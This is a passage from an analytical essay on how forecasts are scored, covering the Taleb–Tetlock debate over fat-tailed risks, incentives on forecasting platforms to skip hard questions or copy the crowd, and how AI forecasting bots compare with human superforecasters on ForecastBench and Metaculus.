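Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, has a more basic objection. He thinks that for most disasters, the probability that the event happens is the wrong thing to forecast, however well one does it. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), he and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the superforecasting research, applied a distinction from *Dynamic Hedging*, Taleb's 1997 book on options trading, to forecasting tournaments. They separated bets that pay a fixed amount on a yes or a no from exposures whose losses depend on how large the event turns out to be. They argued that most real exposures are of the second kind.

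*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) shows how little a yes-or-no forecast can reveal about the expected loss. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance of an AI accident that costs more than $1 billion. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected loss of $10 million, but this counts every such accident as costing exactly $1 billion. If losses followed a bell curve, correcting for this would add about 14%. Many kinds of disaster loss are closer to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The average loss among accidents above the threshold is then $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the threshold. For $\alpha = 1.16$, the value that matches 20% of people owning 80% of the land, the multiplier is a little over 7, and the expected loss is more than $70 million. For $\alpha = 1.1$,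 the expected loss is $110 million. Two forecasters could both say 1%, get the same score on every question of this type, and still disagree by tens of millions of dollars about what a company should pay for insurance.

Large losses can become less likely while contributing more to the expected loss. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail. If the average loss stays fixed and the spread parameter doubles from 1 to 2, the chance of an above-average loss falls from 31% to 16%, but the share of the total expected loss that comes from such losses rises from 69% to 84%. A forecaster could therefore be right to halve the probability even though large losses had come to matter more.

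Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used this point to attack superforecasting, which they called a "masquerade", in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). They said that the Brier score suits yes-or-no events but not the underlying quantities, which risk managers care about. They estimated that pandemic deaths have a tail exponent $\alpha$ below 1, which makes the theoretical average infinite.

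Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The intelligence agencies wanted better probabilities on questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers deliberately chose events that experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters worked on tail risks, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events became rarer. They agreed that tail risks would call for forecasts of whole distributions and a score such as the log score, which they described as "extremely punitive" towards people who miss tiny-probability events.

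Tetlock and colleagues did not concede that extreme risks can be managed without probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors had accepted that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone could identify those claims without judging how likely the catastrophes are. They used approximate curves based on earlier tournaments to illustrate what forecasting skill might add. To catch half of the real events, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms on 31% of the non-events, and superforecasters on 16%. If this skill carried over to 1,000 possible dangers of which 10 were real, which is a generous assumption, both groups would catch 5 of the real dangers, but the ordinary forecasters would raise about 307 false alarms and the superforecasters about 158. That reduction would be useful, though about 97% of the superforecasters' alarms would still be false.

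In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected the suggestion that the two programmes complement each other, and asked for proof that better probabilities help decision-makers. They questioned whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and colleagues had offered a different example, in which intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 raise a president's estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Each example suits the side that chose it. Moving from 15% to 17% affects only decisions with thresholds between those figures, and there may be none, whereas moving from 1% to 10% affects every decision with a threshold in that range, which could include stockpiling masks and paying for vaccine research.

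Taleb's point about size applies unevenly to AI. It has little force against the XPT's extinction question, because the loss is nearly the same whenever the answer is yes. It has much more force against the tournament's question about catastrophe, which covered anything that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and so put 800 million deaths and 8 billion under the same yes. An equation in the reply by Taleb and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. Write $P_x$ for the probability of a loss greater than $x$. The expected loss from events above a threshold $K$ is then

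$$K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

The second term consists of probabilities for yes-or-no questions about larger and larger losses. Taleb objects that a loss with no upper limit would need infinitely many such questions. The number of possible deaths is limited, though, and forecasts at five or six levels between a tenth of humanity and all of it would give a fair idea of the total. Each added question would concern an event at least as rare as the one before, so the Brier score would be even worse at showing whose answers were right.

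## How easy questions and skipped questions shape forecasting rankings

Forecasters on most public platforms choose which questions to answer, and that choice can affect their average score more than their skill does. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who states $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is the lowest, and therefore best, score anyone can expect on that question. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and close to zero for anything nearly certain. The table compares a forecaster who always states the true chance with one whose probabilities are always ten percentage points too high.

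| True chance | Perfect forecaster | Ten points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.260 |

If the clumsy forecaster predicts only events that have a 1% chance of happening and the perfect one predicts only coin tosses, the clumsy one scores about twelve times better.

Everybody scores well on near-certain questions, so nobody can stand out on them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on all the coin tosses, and averages 0.125 (lower is better). Another knows only that each rare event has a 5% chance, but has enough insight into the coin tosses to cut the score on them from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with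 an average of about 0.10. If the rare events were AI accidents and the coin tosses were elections, the forecaster who was better at elections would rank above the one who predicted every accident.

### When a good forecaster should stay silent

Even a forecaster who knows that an event's true chance is $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$ on that question, which is 0.21 when $q$ is 30%. This expected score rises as $q$ goes from 0% to 50%, then falls. If her average score is 0.09, which is the value of $q(1-q)$ at 10% and 90%, any question with a true chance between those two would be expected to worsen her average. The first theorem in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) is that she should skip all such questions if she cares about her score.

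The second theorem covers forecasts that are certain to worsen her score of 0.09. If she says 40%, she scores 0.16 when the event doesn't happen and 0.36 when it does, both worse than 0.09. The same is true of any forecast between 30% and 70%, because 0.09 is 0.3².

Suppose a contested AI bill has a 40% chance of passing. A company or a ministry might want a forecaster's opinion on it, but giving one would damage her record. She could repair the record by answering a few dozen easy questions, such as whether AI will wipe out humanity this month. Sempere and Lawsen object that people who need answers to particular questions should not reward forecasters for picking easy ones.

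Scoring forecasters against the crowd can still reward them for skipping questions. A relative Brier score is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's, so a negative number means she did better. The third theorem shows that if a platform averages these relative scores, she should skip any question on which she expects to beat the crowd by less than she usually does. For example, if everyone else says 5% and she knows for certain that the event won't happen, she can say 0% and beat them by 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so even this perfect answer would worsen a good forecaster's average.

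The problem goes away if the platform adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, because any forecast better than the crowd's then improves the forecaster's total. CSET-Foretell did this. The other two platforms in the paper were Good Judgment Open and Metaculus.

### Why copying the crowd pays

Adding up relative scores creates a different temptation. Say three people have answered a question with 10%, 30% and 80%, and a fourth, who knows nothing about the subject, enters their average, 40%. If the event happens, the copier scores 0.36 and the other three average about 0.447. If it doesn't, the copier scores 0.16 and the others average about 0.247. The copier wins by 0.087 either way. In general, for $n$ forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar p$ and outcome $y$,

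$$\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y)^2-(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the crowd's forecasts, which is never negative and doesn't depend on the outcome. This proves the fourth theorem, that under summed relative scores, copying the crowd's average is at least as good as skipping the question, and strictly better whenever the crowd disagrees. The gain grows with the disagreement, so a forecaster would benefit greatly from copying the average on a bitterly disputed question about AI.

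Metaculus had a similar weakness in 2021, when its points system rewarded answering as many questions as possible. One of the two authors, himself a top-50 forecaster on the site, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median without thinking. At least one of the top ten was doing worse per question than the community forecast. Copying also makes the community forecast slower to react to news, since people who copy hundreds of forecasts rarely go back to update them. Sempere and Lawsen were less worried about newcomers who start from the community forecast and adjust it a little, because those adjustments may improve it.

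### How Metaculus changed its rules

Metaculus stopped using points as its main score in late 2023 and now uses two scores built on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same chance. For a yes-or-no question, if $p$ is the probability she gave to what happened,

$$\text{Baseline} = 100\,(1+\log_2 p).$$

Under the Baseline score, a forecast of 50% scores 0 points, and a forecast of 80% gains 68 points if right and loses 132 if wrong. A forecaster who knows the true chance never expects a negative score, so she has no reason to skip a question when the site adds up scores. But she expects far more points from easy questions than from hard ones, with about 92 for an event that has a 1% chance and 0 for a fair coin flip.

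The Peer score deals with difficulty by comparing her with the $n$ other people who answered:

$$\text{Peer} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\ln p-\ln p_j\right).$$

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament participants by the sum of their Peer scores, counting a skipped question as zero. All participants' Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so one forecaster's score can rise only if others' scores fall, and if everybody gives 99% to the right answer, everybody scores zero.

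Ranking by sums instead of averages changes the standings in *FutureEval*, the contest Metaculus runs for AI forecasting bots. In the spring of 2026, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five, but they finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks by sums because a bot can easily get lucky on a few questions, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. This is sensible, but it puts specialists at a disadvantage. Someone who gives brilliant answers to the thirty questions about AI law and skips the rest will finish behind a decent generalist who answers all 297, even if a reader of the rankings cares only about AI law.

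Forecasters can still get a good Peer score by copying the crowd, because a crowd's median usually beats most of its members on the log score too. The community forecast on Metaculus averages a Peer score of 14.8, enough to place it in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus therefore hides the community forecast for the first part of many tournament questions. A Peer score also depends on who else is forecasting, so a score of 14.8 is less impressive against weak bots than against experienced people. Sempere and Lawsen pointed out that a cheat could even raise their own score by opening puppet accounts and submitting bad forecasts from them.

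### Comparing people who answered different questions

Peer scores only work when people answer the same questions at about the same time. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, can't rely on this. Its superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models have answered none of the same questions. So the institute estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's Brier score.

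Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reads the benchmark's code and finds that the main leaderboard measures a market question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173.

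To publish a number that looks like a mark out of 100, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. In August the average difficulty was 0.0769, which gives

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769-0.0173}\right)\approx 75.6.$$

Always saying 50% would earn about 50.

The adjustment seems well worth making. In the institute's simulations, where the true order of the forecasters was known, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with that order, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

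However, the difficulty adjustment can change a forecaster's mark even when they make no new forecasts. The superforecasters made none between April and August 2026, but their published mark on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because newer questions had raised the average difficulty, which lowers everyone's mark. The adjustment also makes forecasters look slightly better than they are if they face many questions on which the market is unsure. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 worse. The superforecasters' mix of questions gave them no such advantage.

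### Hard questions about nothing much

These corrections all adjust for how hard a question was, but difficulty is a poor guide to importance. Manifold, one of the sites that supplies questions to ForecastBench, hosts personal questions such as whether the person asking will go to the gym today. These can be very hard to predict, but they matter little to anyone else.

If the true chance of the gym visit is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% expects to gain 2.0 Peer points against a rival who says 50%. If the true chance that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw is 3%, she expects to gain 1.3 points by saying 3% when her rival says 1%. A company that should delay release whenever the chance is above 2% would wrongly release the model if it relied on the rival's forecast, yet the gym question earns her about 50% more points. Under ForecastBench's adjusted Brier score, her expected advantage over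 the rival would be 25 times as large on the gym question (0.01) as on the flaw question (0.0004).

Metaculus lets tournament organisers weight some questions more heavily than others. They typically do this to stop a group of closely related questions from counting several times, rather than to emphasise the most important questions.

### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

By July 2026, the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the overall scores of superforecasters and the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.41). The comparison favors the humans in one respect, because it sets a single system against the median forecast of 39 people, and a crowd's median usually beats its typical member. A reader complained about this in the comments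 on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*.

The AI systems first caught up with the superforecasters in May, on what the Forecasting Research Institute calls dataset questions. Software generates these from templates and from records of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The institute notes that these questions suit machines because they mostly require looking up data and working out how often things happen. It considers market questions a better test of judgment in some ways. Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on those too, and in August it led by 76.6 to 75.6.

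But the forecasters could all see a market price, which was ten days old when forecasts were due. Dominus calculated that anyone who simply submitted that price would score 70.9, and three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested against the market, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. About half the market questions also had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement. Rankings on market questions therefore depend largely on who makes slightly better corrections to a price that is already good.

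Metaculus's contests give a cleaner comparison, because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots and the bots can't see their answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question, which means they gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the Pros did. By the spring of 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, or about 1%, which chance could easily explain. The bot team was behind on yes-or-no questions (by 2.5 points) and multiple-choice questions (by 5.0) but ahead on numerical ones (by 3.5), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. In the summer contest, where the Pros' lead shrank to the 0.26 points mentioned earlier, Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

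The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone and has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Luck played a large part in them. Partway through the summer, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were there again.

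In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans were very slightly better in everything else. By November, Alexander, who wrote that essay, described the AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus numbers are more consistent with the AI forecasters being equal to top humans than with their being better.

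### Questions made from old news

Stronger claims for AI forecasters have often come from backtests, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to restrict it to information available beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found several problems with this method.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer from the question itself. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model given that question in a 2025 test can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the researchers evidently already know the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

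Questions generated from news reports are worse, because newspapers report things that happened and seldom report that nothing did. The answers therefore lean towards yes, and the details are strangely exact. One question in such a dataset was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate, though they admit this is subjective, that nobody would have thought to ask more than 90% of the questions in that dataset beforehand, including this one. Simple classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such clues. Adding near-copies of each question with the opposite answer helped only partly.

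Search engines also leak information about later events into backtests. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, because today's ranking software reflects the date's later significance. For such reasons, *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat backtests as conclusive evidence that bots have matched superforecasters.

ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid most of these problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Their mix of topics is harder to defend. Paleka and colleagues reprint a breakdown of 6,402 early ForecastBench questions. Just over half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. Only 335, about 5%, were about politics and governance. More than half of the questions from Polymarket, a betting site, were about sport.

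### What this says about AI policy

Some leaderboard questions bear directly on AI policy. One question in the spring *FutureEval* contest was whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the answer was yes. Forecasters who do well on questions about wars and elections tend to keep doing well from year to year. A high rank on a broad set of questions is therefore some reason to trust a forecaster on a question like the Anthropic one, with clear rules and an answer within months.

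A forecasting ranking is a poor basis for choosing among the top forecasters. The spring comparison between Pros and bots had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. If ten of those questions had been about AI policy, and scores on them varied as much as on the rest, the margin for those ten alone would be more than 11 points. A bot could be much worse than the Pros on AI policy, and nobody could tell from the results.

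Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the US and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. This is far from the usual kind of forecasting question. One gave a probability of 1% and the other 2.2%. He had an awkward stake in the answer because his movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question lay outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their forecasts challenged his worldview. The leaderboards can't show whether he was right, and if no treaty is signed, both forecasts will get almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 5%.

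There is also some evidence that good forecasters do unusually badly on AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. One such surprise proves very little, but he counts it among many cases in which forecasters underestimated AI progress. Some experts he mentions don't think there is a problem.

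Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting forecasters' results separately by topic and by how far ahead they were looking. For AI policy, those figures would be very uncertain at first, but a ministry could see how few questions they were based on. Until those figures are reported, a ministry with a near-term question about AI regulation may as well choose between a top bot and a team of superforecasters on price. As a test, Alexander paid $8 for a bot to forecast whether the common cold would become half as common by 2040. The bot took five minutes and gave much the same answer as a human superforecaster.

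## Forecasting no change, and what it misses

A status-quo forecast is a prediction that things will stay as they are, or that change will be no more common than it was in the past. In a typical month most governments survive and most companies avoid disaster, so someone who always predicts continuity can build up a strong average score. But their forecasts are the same just before a crisis as in a quiet year.

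### A hundred questions and five changes

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some situation will suddenly change, and 5 of them resolve yes. Dan says 5% every time. Eve says 60% on ten questions, which include 3 of the changes, and 2% on the other ninety, which include the remaining 2. Their Brier scores are

$$\text{Dan: } \frac{5(0.95)^2+95(0.05)^2}{100}=0.0475$$

$$\text{Eve: } \frac{3(0.4)^2+7(0.6)^2+2(0.98)^2+88(0.02)^2}{100}=0.0496$$

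Dan has the better score. Suppose that acting on a question costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if a change occurs, so it is worth acting when the probability of a change is above 20%. Dan's forecasts never reach 20%, so his user never acts and loses 25 from the five changes. Eve's user spends 10 on acting ten times and loses another 10 from the two changes Eve missed, for a total of 20.

Anyone who knew only that about 5% of such situations change would have made the same choices as Dan's user, so Dan's decision value was zero. A user with perfect foresight would have acted only on the five changes, at a total cost of 5. Eve's forecasts therefore achieved a quarter of the possible saving.

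She did exaggerate, though. She gave each of her ten warnings a 60% chance of coming true, and only three did. A third forecaster, Fay, picks out the same ten questions but gives each a 30% chance.

| | Brier | Log | User's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan: 5% on everything | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 25 |
| Eve: 60% on ten, 2% on the rest | 0.0496 | 0.175 | 20 |
| Fay: 30% on ten, 2% on the rest | 0.0406 | 0.157 | 20 |

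Fay beats Dan on both scores, so the Brier score penalises overstated warnings rather than all warnings, though it does so more heavily than this user would. Eve could have given any probability between 20% and 56% on her ten questions and beaten Dan on the Brier score, and the user would have acted the same way. On the log score, she could have gone up to about 73%.

As with forecasters A and B earlier, the better adviser depends on the user's threshold. Eve is better between roughly 2% and 30%, and Dan is better between 30% and 60%. The result also depends on very few events. If one more of the five changes had fallen among Eve's ten questions, she would have easily beaten Dan on the Brier score, with 0.038 to his 0.0475.

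Dan looks even better on calibration, because he said 5% and 5% of the events happened. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everybody else is badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the others did. Yet the second set of forecasts is more useful. The Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better) and the log score both rank it higher, so only the calibration check would mislead a reader.

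### Why zero can beat a warning

Eve's 60% forecasts on her ten questions add up to a Brier penalty of exactly 3, the same as if she had said 0% on all ten. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, for any event less likely than not, forecasting zero gives a better expected Brier score than forecasting more than twice the true probability. They illustrate this with a true chance of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, in Italy, in the days before one struck. At that level, a forecaster who rules out the earthquake has a better expected score than one who gives it a 0.3% chance.

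In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event that happens 10% of the time. The Brier score ranks the 0% forecast higher, even though that forecast treats something that happens regularly as impossible. Jewson calls this "a disaster" and recommends that meteorologists replace the Brier score with a likelihood-based score, which amounts to the log score. Jewson acknowledges that the argument appeals to intuition, and it compares two forecasts that are both wrong, but it still fairly describes how Eve lost.

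In medicine, a warning can score worse than no warning even when nobody has overstated it. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes a hypothetical group of cancer patients, 20% of whom have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is a fairly benign operation, and missing the spread means that the cancer comes back. Among 100 patients, a sensitive test finds 19 of the 20 cases but wrongly flags 40 patients whose cancer has not spread. A more cautious test finds only 10 cases but wrongly flags just 4 patients. If a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%, the sensitive test gets a Brier score of 0.41 and the cautious one 0.14, where lower is better. Telling every patient that the cancer has not spread scores 0.20, which is better than the sensitive test's score.

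Much of that gap comes from treating a positive result as certainty. When Assel and colleagues replaced each result with the actual chance of disease given that result, the sensitive test scored 0.139 and the cautious test 0.117. The sensitive test now beat a flat forecast of 20%, which would score 0.16, but it still ranked behind the cautious test. That order is wrong for a patient who would want the operation at a 5% risk. Assel and colleagues measured this with net benefit, which counts the cases found and, at a 5% threshold, subtracts a nineteenth of a case for each false alarm. The sensitive test had a net benefit of 0.169, the cautious test 0.098, and giving every patient the all-clear zero.

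Assel and colleagues also reversed the setting, with 70% of patients ill and needless treatment the greater harm. The Brier score then ranked the test that found more cases first, although the one with fewer false alarms was better for patients. So the score tends to favour predicting whichever outcome is common, which for questions about sudden change is that nothing happens.

### How often the answer is no

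People tend to ask about events that would be news, and a deadline limits the time each event has to happen. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) examined 200 of ForecastBench's market questions from autumn 2025, and only 12% resolved yes. The share was 11% for Polymarket, 15% for Metaculus and 18% for Manifold.

Some of ForecastBench's template-generated questions are even more lopsided. Twenty asked whether a type of conflict event, such as riots or battles, would rise to more than ten times its recent average in a given country, and none did. Another twenty asked whether a vaccine for a given disease would appear within the next few months, and all resolved no. Five asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, so the status-quo answer was yes, and all five resolved yes. A forecaster who knew nothing about these subjects could get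 all 45 right by predicting no change.

The share of questions that resolve yes can be much higher than 12%. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29% of 1,499 machine-written questions resolved yes, and that the usual rate on Metaculus is about 30%.

On Murphy's 200 questions, a forecast of 0% on every question would score 0.12, a forecast of 12% on every question would score 0.106, and a forecast of 50% on every question would score 0.25. The market prices did far better, at about 0.034. A status-quo forecaster therefore looks good compared with a coin toss and poor compared with a market, and a score published without either comparison is hard to interpret.

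Markets can also lean too far towards no change. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) describes a 2021 market on whether weekly COVID cases in Germany would pass 35,000 in late December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price implied a 3% chance, but cases did pass 35,000. One miss proves little, and these COVID markets attracted only about $8,000 of trading each. But the essay, whose author runs an AI forecasting company, finds the same pattern in the big markets. They are useful for following risks already in the news, but it found no sign that they detect new ones. By the time a story has attracted enough traders to produce a good price, most of the people who need to act have already heard about it.

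### Five recessions out of 153

Governments badly want advance warning of recessions, and economists have a long public record of trying to forecast them. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected economic growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a year as a recession if output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. In April of the year before, private economists' average forecast pointed to a recession in 5 of those 153 cases.

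| When economists made the forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

In April of the year before, the economists called 1,150 of the 1,306 cases correctly. Always predicting "no recession" would have been correct in 1,153, so by that count the economists did slightly worse. But a government that prepared each time they predicted a recession would have prepared 13 times and been right 5 times. That is worth doing if preparing for a recession that does happen saves more than 2.6 times what each preparation costs. The economists' larger failure was that they gave no early warning of the other 148 recessions. Most warnings came only after the recession year had begun.

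These economists forecast growth, not the probability of a recession. An economist who expects 1% growth might also think there is a 30% chance of a recession, and the published number would not show it. The figure of 5 out of 153 may therefore understate how much risk economists saw, but probably not by much. An and colleagues found that early forecasts for recession years were very close to those for all years. If many economists had privately seen trouble coming, their growth forecasts for those years should have been noticeably lower.

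The International Monetary Fund did no better, catching 6 of the 153 in its April forecasts, all of them after the 2008 financial crisis had begun. Mother Jones quotes another count, covering 220 cases between 1999 and 2014 in which an economy grew one year and shrank the next. The IMF predicted none of them in its forecasts from the previous April. If both counts are right, the IMF's six successes must have been in economies that were already shrinking, so even those forecasts only predicted that a decline would continue.

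The cause is less clear. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack the information to predict recessions, or may lack the incentive, because wrongly predicting one could hurt their reputations more than correctly predicting one would help. They lean somewhat towards the first explanation, because economists missed booms in much the same way. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. Reluctance to predict bad news wouldn't explain the missed booms, although reluctance to stand out from other forecasters might.

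### Alexander's rock

Scott Alexander illustrated this problem with a set of fables in 2022. In one, a security guard finds that every noise he checks is the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. The same is true of a futurist in another fable, who gets the best Brier score in his field by dismissing every new invention.

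The most worrying fable concerns a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen's honest volcanologists sometimes report that the lava looks odd, while their rivals secretly follow a rule that the volcano never erupts. Each false alarm embarrasses an honest volcanologist, and the queen promotes the rivals. When the volcano erupts, only the rivals are left to advise her successors. The rule has a 97% chance of holding for a thirty-year career and a 61% chance of holding for five centuries. Alexander adds that the rivals do harm even in quiet years. A queen who starts out 99.9% sure that the volcano won't erupt that year, and then hears a dozen experts agree, may become 99.999% sure, although the experts have only repeated the figure she started with.

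Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied in *Rock is Strong* that the futurist would not have the best record, because strange things occasionally happen and a forecaster who gave them no chance would take a huge penalty. This is true of the log score but not of the Brier score. If one question in a thousand ends in a surprise, saying 0% every time earns an average Brier score of 0.001, while a worrier who says 4% every time expects a worse 0.0025. Always forecasting 0.1% would avoid a huge penalty under either score, but it still wouldn't help the guard decide when to get up.

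Mowshowitz's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is often unclear what "nothing ever changes" means as a forecast. The examples of robbers and eruptions make the rule look easier to apply than it is. Several countries have slid into dictatorship in recent decades, so it isn't obvious whether the rule implies that another will do so in the next ten years or that none will.

### In defence of base rates

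Mowshowitz also defends the rock as a starting point. A guard who thinks every noise has a 50% chance of being a burglar would do much better relying on the rock, provided that he still got up at the sound of breaking glass. The rock is also sometimes right. One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells everyone that it's nothing and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz estimates that she would see about 160,000 patients in that time. If she could have saved two of them, she would have had to investigate 80,000 people for each life saved, and many would have had needless tests and treatment. At that rate, a status-quo forecast may well lead to the best decision available.

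Clever forecasters also often beat simple rules by less than one might expect. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than a simple statistical model on sport, and 6% less on film takings. The sports model was based on which team was at home and how many games each side had won. The essay replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, and that on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points. Part of that lead can come from just knowing the base rate. If about 30% of the questions resolve yes, as is usual on Metaculus, forecasting 30% every time gains 0.04 of the 0.13.

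A dramatic prediction should have to beat the relevant base rate before anyone pays attention to it, but choosing that base rate is difficult. One ForecastBench question is whether French weather stations will record a higher temperature on some future date than on the day of the forecast. Expecting no change gives no useful answer in October, when winter is coming. Murphy looked up how often the temperature around the target date had been above the forecast day's temperature in previous years. Because this was the right base rate, the simple method scored 59, while Cassi's more sophisticated AI forecaster scored 51. Always answering 50% scores 50.

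### When no change is the bold forecast

The weather station example shows that "no change" can mean either that a quantity stays at its present level or that it continues its current trend. Economists who predict 3% growth for a year that ends in recession are extending a trend that then breaks. Extrapolation therefore doesn't protect against sudden reversals, but it does keep forecasters from assuming that steady movement is about to stop.

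How far to trust a trend depends on the series. Murphy sorted 36 American economic series from ForecastBench and judged that roughly 8 had strong trends and 18 moved more or less at random. One of the trending series was the interest rate on six-month government debt, which fell from about 5.25% to 3.5% between 2024 and 2026, but even that rose briefly in the week after one forecast. Murphy's formula for the economic series starts from a straight line through recent data and moves the resulting probability halfway towards 50%. For share prices, where recent movement is almost no help in predicting the next one, the line gets only a tenth of the weight.

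When a trend is fast, a forecast of no change is a bold claim. In a hypothetical case, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled every six months for several years, and forecasters are asked whether it will double in the next twelve months. A forecaster who has learned that exciting predictions usually fail might say 10%. But if the trend continues, the length will quadruple. The answer will be no only if progress falls below half its usual pace, and the forecaster needs a reason to expect that. If growth has averaged two doublings a year and typically varies by half a doubling either way, a bell curve gives about a 98% chance of at least one doubling.

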